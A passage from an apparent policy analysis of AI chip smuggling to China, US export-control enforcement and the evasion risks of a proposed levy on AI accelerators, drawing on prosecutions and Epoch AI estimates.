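The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its dealer calculation.

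Epoch AI's other calculation depends heavily on two cases, which make up nearly 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of known diversions. One is the prosecution over Supermicro servers described below, and the other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone there.

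The estimated total also depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 25% is detected, so it counts four smuggled chips for every known one. It gives the range as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The 25% figure is based partly on research on tax evasion, so citing it as evidence of how often the tax office would catch someone evading a chip levy would be circular.

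Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about a third of China's. They numbered 466,000, or 7% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell accelerators that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, according to its then chief executive. The world total includes computing power owned by many buyers who could get chips legally and had no reason to smuggle. China's share is a better guide to what happens when buyers have a strong motive, but a levy would give few buyers a motive that strong.

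### Three prosecutions

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Over about seven months, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme, and officials seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing planned for February 2026.

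Prosecutors charged two more men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in the same investigation. They allege that straw buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. After officials detained some of the equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story to tell.

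In the largest case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 from a US manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the company was a front, and that at least $510 million of the servers went on to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in spring 2025. To pass a Commerce Department inspection, two brokers allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working servers, after loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto these servers. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

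Ting-Wei Sun, one of the brokers, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. A third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which told reporters the indictment had no impact on its operations, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

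On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on three counts involving more than $300 million of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders there to send the servers to China. Their evidence includes bank records and emails. In one email, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers in a $7.6 million order had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The charges are unproven.

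Investigators in all three cases relied on payments, messages or a stopped shipment. In the Supermicro case, serial numbers helped the smugglers, who meant the inspector to see real numbers on fake machines. Some proposals for chip registers rely on a signed reply from each chip, which would have exposed the fake machines.

Smugglers can expect shorter sentences than the maximums, which run up to 20 years. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

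### The agency that enforces the controls

BIS had a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, and the White House had asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026. BIS spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, which had to cover every controlled product, including weapons parts and goods bound for Russia. California's tax department spends $205 million a year on sales and use tax audits alone.

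Six export control officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia, and one of them handled all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In May 2024 BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. The agency also has little power to investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on moving AI chips as BIS could on stopping them.

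BIS therefore relies on exporters to check their customers, but US law gives exporters a reason not to look closely. They commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, and BIS has been reluctant to fine companies that did not know where their chips were going. Under sales tax, by contrast, a seller without a valid exemption certificate can be liable for the tax. A levy with the same rule would give server makers a much stronger reason to question a suspicious buyer.

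*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes certifying distributors and requiring chips to be shipped by approved freight companies that keep digital records. These companies would have to report to BIS, giving it information about the chips' journey after the first sale. A tax office would need such reports only if its levy depended on where the hardware went.

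### Whether evading a levy would pay

Leaving conscience aside, an owner gains from evasion if

S > p × B + c

S is the charge an evader saves, p is the chance of detection, B is the bill if the evader is caught (the unpaid charge plus the penalty) and c is the cost of concealment. For a smuggler, S is the extra price a buyer in China will pay.

Estimates of that premium vary. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker on its list sold servers worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28%. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States.

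The table applies the comparison to an accelerator that costs $50,000, including its share of the server, and assumes that concealment costs $2,000. For a levy, the penalty is twice the unpaid charge. For smuggling, the penalty is $100,000, because US export law allows a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction. The table leaves out prison and seizure of the goods.

| What the evader gains | Amount | Bill if caught | Net gain at a 25% chance | Net gain at a 5% chance |
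|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% levy saved | $1,000 | $3,000 | –$1,750 | –$1,150 |
| A 25% levy saved | $12,500 | $37,500 | $1,125 | $8,625 |
| A 28% smuggling premium | $14,000 | $100,000 | –$13,000 | $7,000 |
| A 50% smuggling premium | $25,000 | $100,000 | –$2,000 | $18,000 |
| A 100% smuggling premium | $50,000 | $100,000 | $23,000 | $43,000 |

If smugglers faced a 25% chance of a maximum fine, those who earned a 28% premium would lose money on average. Some accept such margins, which suggests that they expect a much lower chance of punishment. Epoch AI counts a scheme as detected if it appears in a news report, even if no one is fined. Many of the middlemen also live outside the United States, and Grunewald and Fist note that smuggling US technology to China has rarely led to penalties.

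A 25% levy would therefore be at risk of evasion, because evading it would save almost as much as the smallest premium for which smugglers are known to have worked. Heavier penalties would help deter evasion. If the penalty were the full value of the hardware, as it can be for customs fraud, an evader would lose $5,125 on average at a 25% chance of detection, but would still profit at a 5% chance.

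The low rate makes evasion unprofitable only because concealment costs something. If it cost nothing, both S and B would rise in proportion to the rate, and evading either levy would be profitable whenever the chance of detection was below one in three. A reseller that can leave a sale off its return may spend $50 on concealment. At a 5% chance of detection, it would gain $800 by evading the 2% levy. Sellers can also miss a small charge through confusion, as California expected with its battery fee. A low rate discourages elaborate schemes, but the tax office still has to check that sellers file.

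Some smuggling would also disappear if buyers could pay a levy instead. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on chips, not money. When the United States lifted its ban on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. This evidence is limited because China restricted imports of the H20 soon afterwards.

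### Which levies the smugglers' methods would defeat

The front company in the Supermicro case allegedly lied about where the servers were going, but it paid for them on ordinary invoices. Because the manufacturer recorded every sale, a 2% levy at first sale would have raised $50 million on those $2.5 billion of servers, whether they ended up in Malaysia or China.

A levy with exemptions would be much easier to evade by the same methods. A buyer who can invent a customer in Singapore could claim an exemption for an invented research project, and false end-use claims are already the simplest way to evade the US tariff. Importers could describe accelerators as generic computer parts to evade any levy that customs collects. Grunewald and Fist found that smugglers had even labelled shipments as tea or toys.

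The dummy servers would matter most for a yearly levy on ownership, though an evader would use the trick in reverse. Smugglers use dummies to convince inspectors that machines they have moved are still in place. An owner evading the levy would have to hide machines in a working data centre, which is harder because those machines need power, cooling and network connections.

The tax office also learns little about a chip's later owners from a lawful first sale. A CBS News investigation found that some US companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The tax office would already have collected a levy on the first sale by then, but it would have to find the new owner to collect a yearly levy.

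### Large operators and resellers

Suppose the operator of the invented data centre hides 3,000 of its 60,000 accelerators, worth $150 million. It saves $3 million if the levy is 2%, or $37.5 million if it is 25%. But if it leaves the accelerators out of its accounts, it also can't deduct their cost from its taxable income. At the 21% federal tax rate, that deduction is worth $31.5 million, which is about ten times the saving from the 2% levy and most of the saving from the 25% levy. The operator could include the accelerators in its income tax return and omit them only from its levy return, but an auditor could then find them by comparing the two.

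Lenders and insurers also want lists of the machines, and an operator that gives them a longer list than it gives the tax office creates evidence of fraud. Employees who install the servers can also report it.

Owners who hide accelerators could also lose access to the maker's repairs. An Nvidia spokesman said the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). A law could similarly bar makers from repairing accelerators on which nobody had paid the levy. If 5% of the hidden accelerators failed each year, replacing them would cost $7.5 million a year, or $37.5 million over five years, as much as evading the 25% levy had saved. But buyers in China still purchase smuggled chips without this support, so losing it does not deter everyone.

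Electricity records can reveal only large underreporting. If a site with a 100-megawatt contract held 60,000 accelerators, a return that listed 30,000 would be hard to reconcile with the contract. A return that listed 57,000 would be consistent with it, because the site's load varies by much more than 5%.

A reseller has far less to lose. It may hold a few hundred used cards for some weeks in a rented warehouse, with no power contract or lender. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while uncovering one can take investigators years. On 400 used cards at $10,000 each, a 2% levy is $80,000 and a 25% levy is $1 million. Even the 2% levy is more than the cost of a shell company, which the reseller could close before the tax office wrote to it.

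Some smugglers have gone to much more trouble. Grunewald and Fist retell a case in which a broker helped a Chinese buyer create a Malaysian company, with its own website and email address, for a $120 million order. The broker also rented data centre space to hold the 2,400 chips until any inspection by Nvidia was over. Spread over so many chips, these costs would have been a small part of the price.

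Size and audited accounts don't guarantee honesty, however. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculated that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned in 2024–25 came from the alleged front company. Supermicro is publicly traded, and one of the defendants sat on its board. An auditor who checked those sales would have found real orders, deliveries and payments, because the alleged lie was about what the customer did after delivery. Accounts are therefore poor evidence for an exemption that depends on a customer's conduct, though they are good evidence for a levy on sales or owned equipment.

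### Renting chips held elsewhere

A company that cannot buy accelerators can often rent remote access to them, which means using chips in someone else's data centre without receiving the hardware. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered rentals.

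Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly in these conditions. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, but Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally. Epoch AI's estimates leave out such rentals, so they understate the American computing power that Chinese companies used.

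In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers to treat renting out computing to train Chinese companies' AI models as a warning sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule of 19 November 2026 goes much further by requiring a licence to supply chips for large remote customers from China and other restricted countries. The rule's limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which The Vanguard USA puts at about 750 H100s or H200s. Chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

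The rule counts data centres together if they share resources or workloads. As Katten explains, it also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company, so using an intermediary in an allied country doesn't avoid the rule. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres would apparently stay under the limit at every one.

Data centres that already rent out more than the limit to such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must warn buyers about the rule. They count as knowing of a prohibited use if they are aware that it is highly probable, and a data centre's refusal to answer questions about its customers counts against the supplier. Suppliers therefore gain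 less from not asking questions, a practice that has weakened the controls on physical chips.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, and National Law Review mocks this position as retroactive. A legislature that wants a hardware levy to cover rented computing should say so in the statute.

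When chips are rented out, their owner pays any hardware levy charged by the country where the chips are located, regardless of who rents them or from where. A Chinese customer of a Texas data centre would bear part of a US levy through the rental price. The United States would collect nothing on chips in Malaysia, even if every customer were American.

That gives customers a lawful way to avoid the levy without moving any machines. At a yearly ownership cost of 24%, a 2% levy on the invented data centre costs $14.4 million a year, or 1.4% of its receipts, and a 25% levy costs $180 million, or 18%. Few customers would change supplier over a 1.4% price rise, but many would compare prices abroad if the rise were 18%. If another country has spare capacity, sending a training job there takes much less effort than relocating a data centre.

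The United States can attach conditions to chips in foreign data centres because almost all of the best ones rely on American technology. Alberta lacks this power, as do most governments that might adopt a levy. They would have to charge local customers for computing rented abroad. A large foreign cloud company could register and collect the charge, but if the company refused, customers would have to declare the charge themselves, as they do with use tax, which businesses often leave unpaid. Rented computing would be even harder to check because an auditor would find no equipment in the customer's building, only payments in its accounts.
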